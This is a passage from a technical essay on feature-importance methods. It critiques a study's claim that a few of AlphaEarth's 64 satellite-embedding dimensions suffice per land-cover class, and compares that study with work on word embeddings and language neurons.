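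Those substitutes can create the same impossible combinations as permutation. In the regression model of Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues found that SHAP gave the property-tax rate a value of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000 for that house. Correlation also affects rankings in random forests. In simulations reported by *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), both MDI and the tree version of SHAP ranked the real signals below features with no effect when correlation was high.

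### One-at-a-time removal

One-at-a-time removal, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, leaves out a single dimension, retrains the classifier and measures the loss in performance. Removing A and A′ together lowers performance by 40 points, but removing either one alone has no effect because the retrained classifier can use the other. Removing B lowers performance by 5 points, so B appears to be the only dimension that matters when dimensions are removed one at a time.

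Bladen and colleagues derived formulas that explain the contrast with permutation in linear regression. They measure importance as the square root of the increase in squared error. If β is a feature's coefficient and Δ is the strength of the dependence between features, from 0 for none to 1 for identical features, then

permutation importance = β × √(2 × variance of the feature),

one-at-a-time importance ≈ β × (1 − Δ).

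A feature's dependence on other features affects its permutation score only through its variance, but shrinks its removal score towards zero. Bladen and colleagues don't regard either score as wrong. Permutation measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a feature, while removal measures whether the prediction task requires that feature.

*iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) proposes a check for hidden pairs, which adds the losses from removing each feature separately, then subtracts the loss from removing both. Removing A or A′ alone loses 0 and removing both loses 40, so the result is 0 + 0 − 40 = −40. A clearly negative result indicates that two useful features can replace each other, and a positive one indicates that they work better together. Even checking every pair would miss a group of three copies, because removing any two leaves the third.

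### Mutual information and standardised mean difference

Two common scores don't need a classifier. Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about the class:

I = H(class) − H(class, given the dimension),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. With two equally common classes, H(class) is 1 bit. Knowing A reduces it to 0.47, so A has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the class, as does A′, while B has 0.05. The score can detect any kind of relationship between one dimension and the class, but it misses dimensions that are informative only in combination. For continuous dimensions, researchers have to estimate it from limited data.

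The standardised mean difference is the gap between a dimension's average inside and outside the class, divided by its standard deviation within the groups. If we code high as 1 and low as 0, its size is 2.67 for A and A′ and 0.47 for B. The score is easy to compute but measures only differences in the average. If a class occupies both extremes of a dimension and everything else lies in the middle, the two averages can be equal and the score zero, even though a decision tree could isolate the class with two splits.

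Since both methods score each dimension separately, near-copies all receive full credit.

| Method | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI, in a forest that uses A and A′ equally | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Permutation, in a tree that uses A but not A′ | 42.5 points | 0 | 7 points |
| Shapley values of accuracy | 20 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| One-at-a-time removal | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.05 bits |
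| Standardised mean difference | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.47 |

A 98% threshold requires 93.1% accuracy here, and the smallest subsets that reach it pair B with either A or A′. MDI, Shapley values, mutual information and the standardised mean difference all rank A and A′ as the top two. That pair reaches only 90%, so a study using any of these rankings would report a minimal subset of three. Removing one dimension at a time finds a correct pair, but only because B has no copy. If B had one too, all the dimensions would score zero.

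### Adding and deleting dimensions

Adding the top k dimensions and retraining shows whether those k are sufficient. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues did this with MDI rankings of the AlphaEarth embedding. Dimensions that are near-copies of each other can inflate the resulting count of dimensions, as in the table. The test is also a weak check on the ranking, because many different sets of k dimensions may do well in a redundant embedding.

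Deleting the top k dimensions and retraining tests whether the remaining dimensions can replace them. The best-known use of this procedure is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark that Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested whether popular attribution methods find the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an average value, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.

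Three widely used methods were no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse. Only methods that averaged squared scores, or took the variance of scores, over noisy copies of the image clearly beat random choice. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels instead of deleting them. All the methods then scored about the same, so deletion was much better at separating good rankings from bad ones.

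The benchmark also showed why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network was 76.68% accurate with complete images. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, while a network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

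Hooker and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data with 16 dimensions, of which four were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless dimensions first. Accuracy dropped quickly when they deleted dimensions in that order without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

Retraining the classifier after deleting dimensions can hide the effect of the deletion. If several dimensions contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is gone, so Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of deletion. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that, in images, the pattern of missing pixels can also give the retrained network clues about the class. Deleting the same dimensions from every embedding avoids this second problem because the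 pattern never varies.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in the benchmark, which favours methods that delete solid blocks of pixels. Blurring the maps of pixel scores can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the benchmark results in 76 of 81 comparisons. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half of the pixels were missing at random, but 28% when the missing half formed one rectangle.

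Embeddings have no such spatial layout, but Song and colleagues also prove a more general point with only two coordinates. If the first coordinate determines the class, a rule that always deletes the first coordinate gets the best possible result, even though it uses no information about the model. A large drop after deletion therefore shows that the deleted dimensions held information about the class that the rest could not replace, but not that the original classifier relied on them.

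To test whether a classifier relies on certain dimensions, researchers delete them or set them to zero and keep the classifier fixed. But the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Zero can be an informative value, and AlphaEarth embeddings all have length 1, so setting some coordinates to zero produces vectors that never occur naturally. Replacing a dimension with its average is often milder, but the ImageNet network's accuracy still fell to 0.5% with average values. Comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random dimensions in the same way helps separate reliance on the chosen dimensions from the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

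### A procedure for a sound study

These problems suggest four steps for anyone who wants to report a minimal subset.

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts. Rank the dimensions on the first, choose how many to keep on the second and report performance on the third. For maps, the parts should cover separate areas, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. When Hou and colleagues trained a neural network to detect slums, its median F1 score was 0.763 on randomly chosen test patches but 0.538 on separate blocks of the same cities.

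2. Repeat the ranking with different samples, random seeds and types of classifier. *MinShap* (2026) measures the agreement between selected sets with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight dimensions that share four score 4/12, or 0.33. Low agreement can result from noise or from near-copies taking each other's places. Grouping correlated dimensions before ranking them helps to tell which. In the breast-tumour example, scikit-learn grouped the features this way, and a forest retrained on the selected ones was still 97% accurate.

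3. Compare the subset with random subsets of the same size, retraining the classifier for each. If the ranked subset beats 100 random ones, the probability that a meaningless ranking would do so is about 1%. If many random subsets also meet the retention threshold, the embedding is highly redundant and the particular dimensions in the ranked subset are not special. For a subset of eight out of 64, about a third of random subsets of eight have no dimension in common with it.

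4. Train a new classifier on the complement, the dimensions left after removing the subset. If it meets the threshold, the embedding contains enough information about the class elsewhere, and none of the selected dimensions is necessary. If it fails, remove the same number of random dimensions and retrain, to check that the loss doesn't come simply from having fewer dimensions. The classifier should be at least as flexible as the one used for the ranking.

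## Counting dimensions per class in a satellite embedding

In March 2026, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues reported how many of the AlphaEarth embedding's 64 dimensions a classifier needs to identify each type of land cover. In more than 130,000 experiments, they found that 2 to 12 dimensions are enough, depending on the class, and they listed the dimensions for each class. The experiments support the counts better than they support the lists.

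### How AlphaEarth produces its 64 numbers

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of about 480 million parameters that takes in a year of optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites and radar images from Sentinel-1. For each ten-metre square of land, it produces an embedding of 64 numbers. During training, small networks called decoders reconstruct the original measurements from the embedding, and the whole system is adjusted to reduce their errors. The decoders also predict measurements that the network never receives as input, including elevation, temperature, rainfall, vegetation height and the amount of water stored in the ground. Training also matches embeddings of places to text about them, taken from Wikipedia articles and records of species sightings.

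One of the prediction targets is the National Land Cover Database, a map of the United States with 16 land-cover classes. According to Google's catalogue entry for the dataset, the released version of the model also trained on the US government's Cropland Data Layer, which supplies the labels in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*. Both maps cover only the United States, and each has a quarter of the weight of most other targets. Still, AlphaEarth had some direct training in recognising land cover, so it is unsurprising that classifiers can find land-cover classes in its embeddings.

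Every embedding has length 1, so the squares of its 64 numbers add up to 1. This makes each embedding a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions, and the angle between two points measures how much the two places differ. If all the dimensions contributed equally, each number would be either 0.125 or −0.125. The fixed length makes the numbers slightly redundant, because any 63 of them determine the size of the last one, though not its sign. Google stores each number in one byte, so an embedding takes up 64 bytes.

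Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* compares the embedding to principal component analysis, a method that re-expresses data along the directions that carry the most variance. Principal components are ordered by variance, but AlphaEarth's dimensions have no such order. The training objective also doesn't favour the axes over other directions. It pushes the embeddings of randomly paired places towards right angles and pulls together the embeddings produced for the same place from complete and incomplete data. Both goals depend only on angles, which stay the same when all the embeddings are rotated together. The decoders receive a randomly perturbed copy of the embedding, but the noise is equally likely in every direction around it, and the decoders could undo a rotation in their first layer.

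The axes could still have become special during training, as they seem to have done in language models. Google advises using all 64 dimensions together because single dimensions "are not independently interpretable". That is a reason not to give each dimension a meaning, though a few of them may still be enough to classify land.

### How the experiments worked

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues took their labels from WorldCover 2020, a global map from the European Space Agency that assigns each ten-metre square to one of 11 classes. In each experiment, they trained a classifier to separate one class from everything else in one randomly chosen region. They trained it on 75% of the examples and tested it on the other 25%. They used four types of tree-based classifier in all.

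The baseline was the performance of a classifier that used all 64 dimensions. The researchers then ranked the dimensions by MDI and retrained on the top one, the top two and so on up to the top 30. For each class, they averaged the performance curves over its experiments and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which the average reached 98% of the baseline.

The researchers chose a threshold on performance because they consider a cut-off on the importance scores arbitrary. A performance threshold ties the subset to what a classifier can do with it, but 98% is still a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that another figure would give different subsets.

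Because the experiments are regional, a class's count can be smaller than the number of dimensions needed to pick out that class from land worldwide. A water classifier in a desert mainly has to tell lakes from bare ground, while one in a river delta has to tell water from flooded vegetation. Mangroves grow only on warm coasts, so a mangrove classifier seldom has to tell them from tundra or glaciers.

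### What the labels measure

WorldCover is itself the output of a classifier. Van De Kerchove, Zanaga and colleagues (2021) explain in *WorldCover Product User Manual* that the map comes from boosted decision trees trained on 131 features. Sentinel-2 provides 90 of these and Sentinel-1 provides 16, while the rest describe elevation, slope and position. Expert rules then combine the results of several models, using other maps of water, mangroves and settlements. AlphaEarth also uses Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images, so the experiments measure how well one set of trees can reproduce the output of another set that used much of the same satellite data. This may be easier than predicting what an observer on the ground would report.

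The cropland class is also narrower than its name suggests. It includes only annual crops, so oil palm and olive plantations count as tree cover. Greenhouses count as built-up land, and a field left uncultivated for the year may count as grassland. The eight dimensions for cropland are therefore enough to recognise annual crops in the map, a narrower task than recognising farmland.

*WorldCover Product Validation Report* (Tsendbazar, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared the map with expert interpretations of about 1.9 million ten-metre squares and found that it was right for 74.4% of the land. Accuracy varied greatly by class. The map was right for 93.9% of the land it showed as snow or ice, but for only 27.8% of the land it showed as herbaceous wetland. About a third of the land it showed as shrubland was grassland.

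Random errors in the labels make a 98% threshold more lenient. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of cases right in a balanced two-class task, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 72.5%, and a subset of dimensions passes with 98% of that, or 71.05%. This corresponds to a true accuracy of 92.1%, so real errors can rise from 50 to 79 per thousand. With perfect labels, the threshold would allow only 69. Some of WorldCover's errors are probably systematic, such as a type of dry grassland that it always labels as shrubland. A classifier can learn such errors, and a minimal subset may include some dimensions because they help reproduce them.

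### The counts

For each class, the table lists the number of dimensions, the dimensions that Benavides-Martínez and colleagues name, and what share of the land WorldCover assigns to the class really belongs to it, as measured by Tsendbazar and colleagues.

| Class | Dimensions needed | Named dimensions | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | A62, A64 | 88.5% |
| Mangroves | 4 | A05, A10, A27, A53 | 68.6% |
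| Built-up | 5 | A08, A09, A35, A37, A56 | 67.7% |
| Snow/ice | 5 | A03, A15, A45, A56, A61 | 93.9% |
| Tree cover | 6 | A16, A23, A28, A34, A51, A52 | 80.8% |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | A04, A10, A11, A14, A25, A29, A36 | 27.8% |
| Cropland | 8 | A03, A07, A12, A14, A50, A51, A60, A61 | 81.1% |
| Bare ground | 10 | A10, A13, A36, A37, A45, A52, A55, A59, A61, A63 | 87.5% |
| Grassland | 10 | A03, A13, A14, A28, A40, A41, A43, A45, A60, A62 | 69.3% |
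| Moss/lichen | 12 | A07, A08, A15, A37, A43, A44, A53, A55, A56, A57, A59, A61 | 48.6% |
| Shrubland | 12 | A03, A13, A18, A21, A26, A34, A40, A45, A51, A52, A60, A62 | 38.6% |

The researchers' table of counts leaves out snow and ice. The figure of five for that class is the number of dimensions they associate with it in their table of shared dimensions, which are those in more than one class's subset. For the other ten classes, the number of dimensions in each named list matches the published count.

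Benavides-Martínez and colleagues attribute the differences to how distinctive each class is in the sensor data. For example, water absorbs nearly all infrared light, whereas shrubland blends into grassland and bare ground, which fits their places at the two ends of the table. They also rank the classes by how much their pixels vary in Sentinel-2 images, and suggest that more varied classes need more dimensions. But built-up land, which ranks as the most varied, needs only five. Variety within a class therefore doesn't predict the count well, probably because roofs and roads can differ greatly from each other and still be easy to tell from vegetation.

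Label errors don't explain the order either. Moss and shrubland need the most dimensions and have some of the least reliable labels, but wetland has the worst labels of all and needs only seven dimensions, while bare ground has good labels and needs ten. Part of the gap between water and shrubland may come from the threshold, which is easier for easy classes to meet.

The researchers report that classifiers using only the minimal subsets took 20% to 80% less time than classifiers using all 64 dimensions. They also estimate that storing only the selected dimensions could shrink the data by up to 90%. These savings apply to mapping a single class. The 11 lists together contain 43 different dimensions, so mapping every class with them requires storing 43 of the 64 bytes, which saves only about a third of the storage. A subset chosen for all the classes jointly might be smaller.

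### Averaged counts and named lists

Each experiment ranked the dimensions separately. Water's count of two means that, on average, a region's two highest-ranked dimensions came close to the baseline there, and those two could be different in every region. Yet the researchers name a single pair for water, A62 and A64, and a single list for each of the other classes.

The researchers also provide a matrix of how often each dimension ranked first or second for each class. With two places and 64 dimensions, the average frequency is 3.1%. A64, the only dimension listed for water alone, ranked first or second in 13.9% of the water experiments. That is more than four times the average, so the rankings from different regions agree to some extent. But in the other 86.1% of experiments, the two-dimension classifier didn't include A64. The named pair was therefore the top pair in at most 13.9% of the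 experiments, and the count of two comes mostly from experiments with other pairs.

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues do not report training classifiers on a class's named list alone in every region. This test would require only one more classifier per experiment, beyond the 30 that test the ranked subsets.

The outcome would depend on why the rankings differ. Suppose dimension P recognises water with 98% accuracy in half of the regions and 70% in the others, and dimension Q does the reverse. A study that ranks the dimensions separately in each region would find that one dimension is enough for 98% accuracy. But P alone would average only 84% overall, so a single list for the whole world would need both. If P and Q are instead near-copies, either one works everywhere, so the list needs only one of them. The frequencies in the matrix are compatible with both explanations.

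The shape of the embedding gives some support to the idea that different regions need different dimensions. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, studied 12.1 million embeddings from the mainland United States. At 10,000 locations, they found the direction in which the 100 nearest embeddings varied most and compared it with the main direction of variation for the whole country. The average alignment was 0.17, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel. Unrelated directions in 64 dimensions would average about 0.10 (the researchers give 0.125, but their formula yields 0.10). The directions that best predicted properties such as rainfall and elevation also changed with location. But these properties are continuous, and a classifier for water might still be able to use the same dimensions everywhere.

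Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose a subset reaches 100% of the baseline in nine of ten regions and 80% in the tenth. The average is exactly 98%, so the subset passes, although a map of the tenth region would lose a fifth of its accuracy. The share of regions in which a subset passes would be more informative for anyone planning to use it in a particular place.

The matrix also shows that a dimension can be useful for a class without appearing in its list. A02 ranked first or second in 10.9% of the built-up experiments, about three and a half times the average, but it is in no class's minimal subset. In their supplementary charts, the researchers order the dimensions by how often they ranked in the top two and mark those that fall within the class's count. If they also compiled the lists this way, they may have omitted important dimensions for every class that needs more than two.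 For example, a dimension that ranked third in every cropland experiment would be in every eight-dimension subset the researchers tested for cropland, but such a list would omit it because it never ranked in the top two.

The estimated storage savings depend on the named lists. A user has to know that the same two dimensions work everywhere before deleting the other 62 of the 64 numbers for every place on Earth. If the best pair changes from region to region, the user has to keep every dimension that any region needs and find the right ones for each region with a classifier that uses all 64.

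Google numbers the dimensions A00 to A63, while Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number them A01 to A64. If the only difference is that they start counting at one, their A64 is Google's A63, and a user who follows their advice to monitor cities with A09 and A35 should load A08 and A34 from Google's dataset.

### Missing comparisons

The average performance curves rise steeply over the first few dimensions and then level off. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues interpret this as evidence of considerable redundancy. Renninger (2026), in *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation*, more cautiously describes the result as "indicating—though not proving redundancy". The curves would level off if the remaining dimensions repeated the same information, but also if they contained no information about the class.

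The researchers didn't compare their ranked subsets with random ones of the same size, so almost any eight dimensions might do for cropland. Rahman and colleagues' results show why this possibility deserves a test. They calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variation in a set of embeddings:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆₄)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆₄²),

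where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 64 if all the components have equal variance and 1 if a single component has all of it. For AlphaEarth in the mainland United States, it is 13.3, so the variation is about as concentrated as if 13 directions shared it equally.

A low ratio can mean that many dimensions are correlated, so that different subsets would contain much of the same information. It can also mean that some dimensions vary much more than others. The dimensions that vary less can be just as useful to a decision tree, which can place its cut-offs at any scale. The ratio makes it plausible that random subsets would do well, but the experiment is still needed to test this.

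Even if most of the dimensions are redundant for these 11 classes, they might be needed for finer distinctions. Renninger examined 544 cities and found that four standard degrees of urbanisation, from suburb to urban centre, accounted for only 8.9% of the variation in the embeddings within a city. The rest was between places with the same degree of urbanisation. Five dimensions may be enough to recognise built-up land but still lose much of what distinguishes one neighbourhood from another. Renninger also points to AlphaEarth's development tests, which compared versions with 32 to 256 dimensions. Performance on the most detailed tasks, such as identifying types of crop and genera of trees, was better with more dimensions and less training noise than the released model has.

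Benavides-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their importance scores depend on the classifier and the data, and that they didn't check their interpretations of the dimensions against physical measurements. They also expect that a dimension's role could change when a study covers only one part of the world, and note that classification accuracy varied from place to place.

They are similarly cautious about the 21 dimensions that appear in no class's list, which they call uninterpreted. They suggest that these might contain information about other subjects, such as climate or infrastructure, or land-cover signals too weak for their experiments to detect. A02's frequent high rank for built-up land suggests that some may also contain land-cover information that the selected dimensions already provide.

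## Sorting dimensions into specialist and shared

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues also give each AlphaEarth dimension a role by counting how many of their 11 lists it is on. A dimension on only one class's list is a specialist. A dimension on several lists is shared, and they call it a low-generalist if it is on two, a mid-generalist if it is on three and a high-generalist if it is on four or more.

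This produces 20 specialists, 11 low-generalists, 9 mid-generalists and 3 high-generalists, and leaves 21 dimensions unselected. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues interpret the result as a hierarchy, from dimensions for a single type of land cover to dimensions for broad environmental gradients. But lists filled at random would produce similar counts, so these counts are weak evidence for a hierarchy.

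### The roles of the AlphaEarth dimensions

A64 is a specialist for water, and A09 and A35 are specialists for built-up land. A10 is a mid-generalist because it is on the lists for bare ground, herbaceous wetland and mangroves. Wetland has the most specialists, with four, and shrubland has three. Built-up land, cropland, mangroves, tree cover and moss have two each, while water, grassland and bare ground have one each. Snow and ice has none, since all five of its dimensions are also on other lists.

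The researchers write that specialists outnumber shared dimensions, but their tables list 20 specialists and 23 shared dimensions. Specialists fill only 20 of the 81 places in the 11 lists.

They also suggest that classes with clear physical signatures, such as water and cities, tend to have specialists. Snow and ice doesn't fit this pattern, because it has no specialist even though it has the most reliable WorldCover labels. Wetland, which has the least reliable labels, has the most specialists.

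Their description of high-generalists has a similar problem. They say these dimensions contribute little to recognising any individual class, but A03, one of the three high-generalists, ranked first or second in 15.8% of the snow and ice experiments. That is the highest figure in the part of the frequency matrix they print, above the 13.9% for A64 and water.

### How the dimensions got their meanings

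The researchers interpreted the dimensions after sorting them. For each specialist, they described what makes its class distinctive, so all four wetland specialists share one explanation. Built-up land, for example, contains artificial materials that reflect shortwave infrared light and return strong radar signals. This helps explain why a classifier can recognise cities, but not what A09 measures or how it differs from A35.

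For a shared dimension, they looked for a property that its classes have in common. If they found none, they used maps, satellite images and published research to check whether the classes occur near each other. They interpreted A10 as a gradient from dry soil to flooded land, and A62, which is on the lists for grassland, shrubland and water, as vegetation along rivers. They labelled A53, which is on the lists for mangroves and moss, "extreme conditions" because mangroves tolerate salt and lichens tolerate cold or drought.

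The researchers found an interpretation for all 23 shared dimensions. A method this flexible would rarely fail to find one, because most types of land cover share some property or occur side by side somewhere on Earth. To test the interpretations, the researchers could mix the real combinations of classes with random ones and ask ecologists to explain them all. If the explanations for the random combinations were equally convincing, we would learn little about the embedding from the interpretations.

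No two classes have the same pattern of dimensions, so the researchers compare each pattern to a DNA fingerprint. Random lists of dimensions would be just as distinctive, because there are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 dimensions out of 64, and two random lists of that length would almost never match.

### Comparison with random lists

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues don't report how many specialists chance alone would produce, but we can calculate it from the lengths of their lists. Suppose each list keeps its length but contains dimensions drawn at random from the 64. A list of s dimensions leaves out any particular dimension with probability 1 − s/64. The lengths are 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12, so the probability that all 11 lists leave it out is

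(62 × 60 × 59² × 58 × 57 × 56 × 54² × 52²) / 64¹¹ = 0.256.

Multiplying by 64 gives an average of 16.4 unselected dimensions. To find the probability that a dimension is on water's list alone, we replace water's factor of 62/64 with 2/64. Doing the same for each class and adding the results gives 0.376, or an average of 24.1 specialists among the 64 dimensions.

| Role | Number of lists | AlphaEarth | Average for random lists |
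|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 0 | 21 | 16.4 |
| Specialist | 1 | 20 | 24.1 |
| Low-generalist | 2 | 11 | 15.7 |
| Mid-generalist | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| High-generalist | 4 or more | 3 | 1.8 |

AlphaEarth therefore has fewer specialists than random lists would produce on average, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the random counts, which is 3.8. It is also unsurprising that snow and ice has no specialist, because a class with five randomly chosen dimensions has none about one time in five.

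The larger difference is in the number of unselected dimensions. Random lists would leave out 21 or more only about 5% of the time. The number of dimensions shared by each pair of classes, summed over all 55 pairs, is 56 for AlphaEarth, compared with an average of 45.7 for random lists (standard deviation 5.9). The real lists therefore seem to overlap slightly more than chance would predict. Some dimensions may be useful for many classes, or the importance scores may favour certain dimensions whatever the class.

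The comparison concerns only how many dimensions have each role, so a particular dimension can still have a real connection to a particular class. A64 often ranked high for water, and with roughly 10,000 experiments per class, that can't be sampling noise. It ranked in the top two in only 0.4% of the built-up experiments and 0.6% of the snow and ice experiments.

Overlap between particular classes can also be informative. Grassland has ten dimensions and shrubland has 12, and they share six. Random lists of these lengths would share 1.9 on average, and would share six or more only about once in 560 draws. Even with 55 pairs of classes, the probability of finding an equally unlikely overlap by chance is below 10%. The two classes also look similar on the ground, which makes a real connection more plausible. But WorldCover often labels grassland as shrubland, so some of the overlap may come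 from errors in the map.

Mangroves and tree cover, by contrast, share no dimensions, although both are dense woody vegetation. This is weak evidence that the embedding represents them differently, because random lists of four and six dimensions usually don't overlap either.

### How the labels depend on the list of classes

A specialist is exclusive to one class only among the classes a study tests. Suppose the researchers had run no experiments for moss and had left its pixels among the examples of "everything else". The other ten lists would be the same, but moss's two specialists, A44 and A57, would become unselected. Seven low-generalists would become specialists for their one remaining class, including A15, which would give snow and ice a specialist. The number of specialists would rise from 20 to 25, with no change to the embedding.

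Adding classes has the opposite effect on existing specialists. If a new class needs eight dimensions and its list is random, it leaves out any given specialist with probability 56/64, or 0.875. The probability that a specialist survives ten such classes is

0.875¹⁰ = 0.26.

Only about five of the 20 specialists would remain specialists. About eight of the unselected dimensions would become specialists for one of the new classes, for a total of about 13 specialists. The number of shared dimensions would roughly double, from 23 to 45.

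Ten more classes is a modest extension, since cropland alone could be divided into wheat, maize, rice and many other crops. The lists of dimensions these classes use would probably not be random, because wheat and maize might share some dimensions with cropland. If those included A12 and A50, the cropland specialists, the two would no longer be exclusive to one class, even though they still responded only to crops.

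Which dimensions go unselected also depends on the class list. *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (2026) compared the 64 dimensions with 26 environmental variables, such as rainfall, elevation and soil moisture, across the mainland United States. It found that 62 dimensions correlated with at least one variable more strongly than 0.3, positively or negatively. Only two dimensions did not, so at least 19 of the 21 unselected dimensions did. Such a correlation can be weak, but it shows that these dimensions are not just noise.

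### How the labels depend on the threshold

Raising the retention threshold makes the lists longer, which turns specialists into shared dimensions. If every list were twice as long and its members were random, the average number of specialists would fall from 24.1 to 11.6, and only 3.3 dimensions would remain unselected. If the threshold were so low that each class needed only one dimension, random lists would select about ten dimensions, nine of them specialists. An embedding can thus appear specialised or shared depending on how much accuracy the researcher wants to keep.

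Benavides-Martínez and colleagues justify the 98% threshold by arguing that the remaining 2% is within the uncertainty of the WorldCover labels. But WorldCover is wrong for about a quarter of the land, so the same argument would also justify a threshold of 95% or 90%, which would shorten the lists of dimensions and change the dimensions' roles.

Even with a fixed threshold, the rule treats similar evidence differently for different classes. A03 ranked first or second in 6.6% of the water experiments, 5.6% of the cropland experiments and 5.5% of the grassland experiments. A03 counts as a dimension for cropland and grassland but not for water, because water's list is limited to two dimensions. A04 counts as a wetland specialist, although it ranked in the top two in 7.8% of the snow and ice experiments, two and a half times the average. Its label would change if the snow and ice list were long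 enough to include it.

A study could reduce this problem by reporting each dimension's score for every class alongside its label. It could also sort the dimensions at several thresholds, such as 90%, 95% and 98%, and identify those that are specialists for the same class at every threshold.

### Scoring word embeddings by category

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues had already tried graded scores on word embeddings in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017). They used the GloVe algorithm to make 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 English words. They then collected more than 6,500 words in 110 categories, such as sciences, animals and tools, and measured how strongly each dimension represents each category.

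Their score, the Bhattacharyya distance, compares the values that a dimension takes for words in the category with its values for all other words. If the two groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

¼ ln[¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The distance is zero if the groups have the same mean and spread. In dimension 133, words about cars have a mean of −0.08, close to the vocabulary's −0.04, but a standard deviation of only 0.15, compared with the vocabulary's 0.35. The distance is about 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from the difference in spread, so a score based only on means would miss this dimension's connection to cars.

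Şenel and colleagues found some dimensions that resemble specialists and others that resemble generalists. Dimension 2 mainly represents the sciences, dimension 45 represents housing, rooms and sciences, and dimension 6 represents many categories weakly. Mathematics is concentrated in a few dimensions, while animals and tools are spread over many. When the researchers trained a second embedding from a different random start, it had nearly the same patterns, but with the dimensions in a different order.

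They then tested how readable all the dimensions were. For a category of n words, they took the 5n words with the highest values in a dimension and the 5n with the lowest, and calculated the percentage of the category's words at either end. Each dimension's score was its best result for any category. With all 110 categories, GloVe dimensions averaged 12.0%, compared with 5.1% for random numbers. Most categories were therefore spread across many dimensions, even though a few dimensions seemed to have a clear topic.

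The scores also depended on the number of categories. With only 30, GloVe averaged 8.4% and random numbers averaged 4.3%. Extra categories give every dimension more chances of a good match, so even random dimensions look more meaningful. But under the AlphaEarth study's rule, extra classes make it harder for a dimension to remain a specialist. Comparing two embeddings fairly therefore requires using the same set of categories for both.

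### Sorting neurons by language

Recent research on language models uses rules much closer to the one for AlphaEarth. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) first selected the 1% of neurons that scored best on a combination of language preference and frequent activity. They then counted the languages, out of ten, in which each neuron was active more often than a fixed cut-off. They classed a neuron as language-specific if it passed the cut-off for one language, language-related if it passed for two to nine, and general if it passed for all ten.

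The cut-off is the same for every language, so the same level of activity always counts equally, which avoids the inconsistency that affects A03. But a neuron can be active in a language without improving the model's answers. The AlphaEarth rule has the advantage of measuring what a classifier can do with the selected dimensions.

In a model trained for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons for each language other than English. English had 46 and 603. They suggest that the model uses English as a common reference, so many of the neurons it uses for English are also used for all the other languages and count as general. Having few specialist neurons therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a class is poorly represented, and the same may be true of snow and ice, with its few specialist dimensions.

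Zhang and colleagues also repeated the sorting with a different set of mathematics problems. The overlap with the original results was 80.7% for language-specific neurons and 92.3% for language-related ones. The language-specific label may be less stable because a neuron loses it as soon as it passes the cut-off for a second language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single cut-off with the full range of a neuron's activity in each language.

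Which dimensions count as specialists depends on which classes a study includes, as closely related languages show. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) identified neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1, using a rule that lets a neuron be specific to more than one language. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, 76.3% of the Swedish neurons and 74.7% of the Danish ones. Under the AlphaEarth rule, none of these 290 could be a specialist. If a study left out Danish, some of them could become specialists for Swedish.

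*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron as shared only if it is important for every language in the study. Adding languages can therefore only reduce the number of shared neurons, whereas adding land-cover classes can only increase the number of shared dimensions. A claim that a model has many shared neurons means little without the definition of sharing and the number of languages studied.

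### Sorting neurons by task

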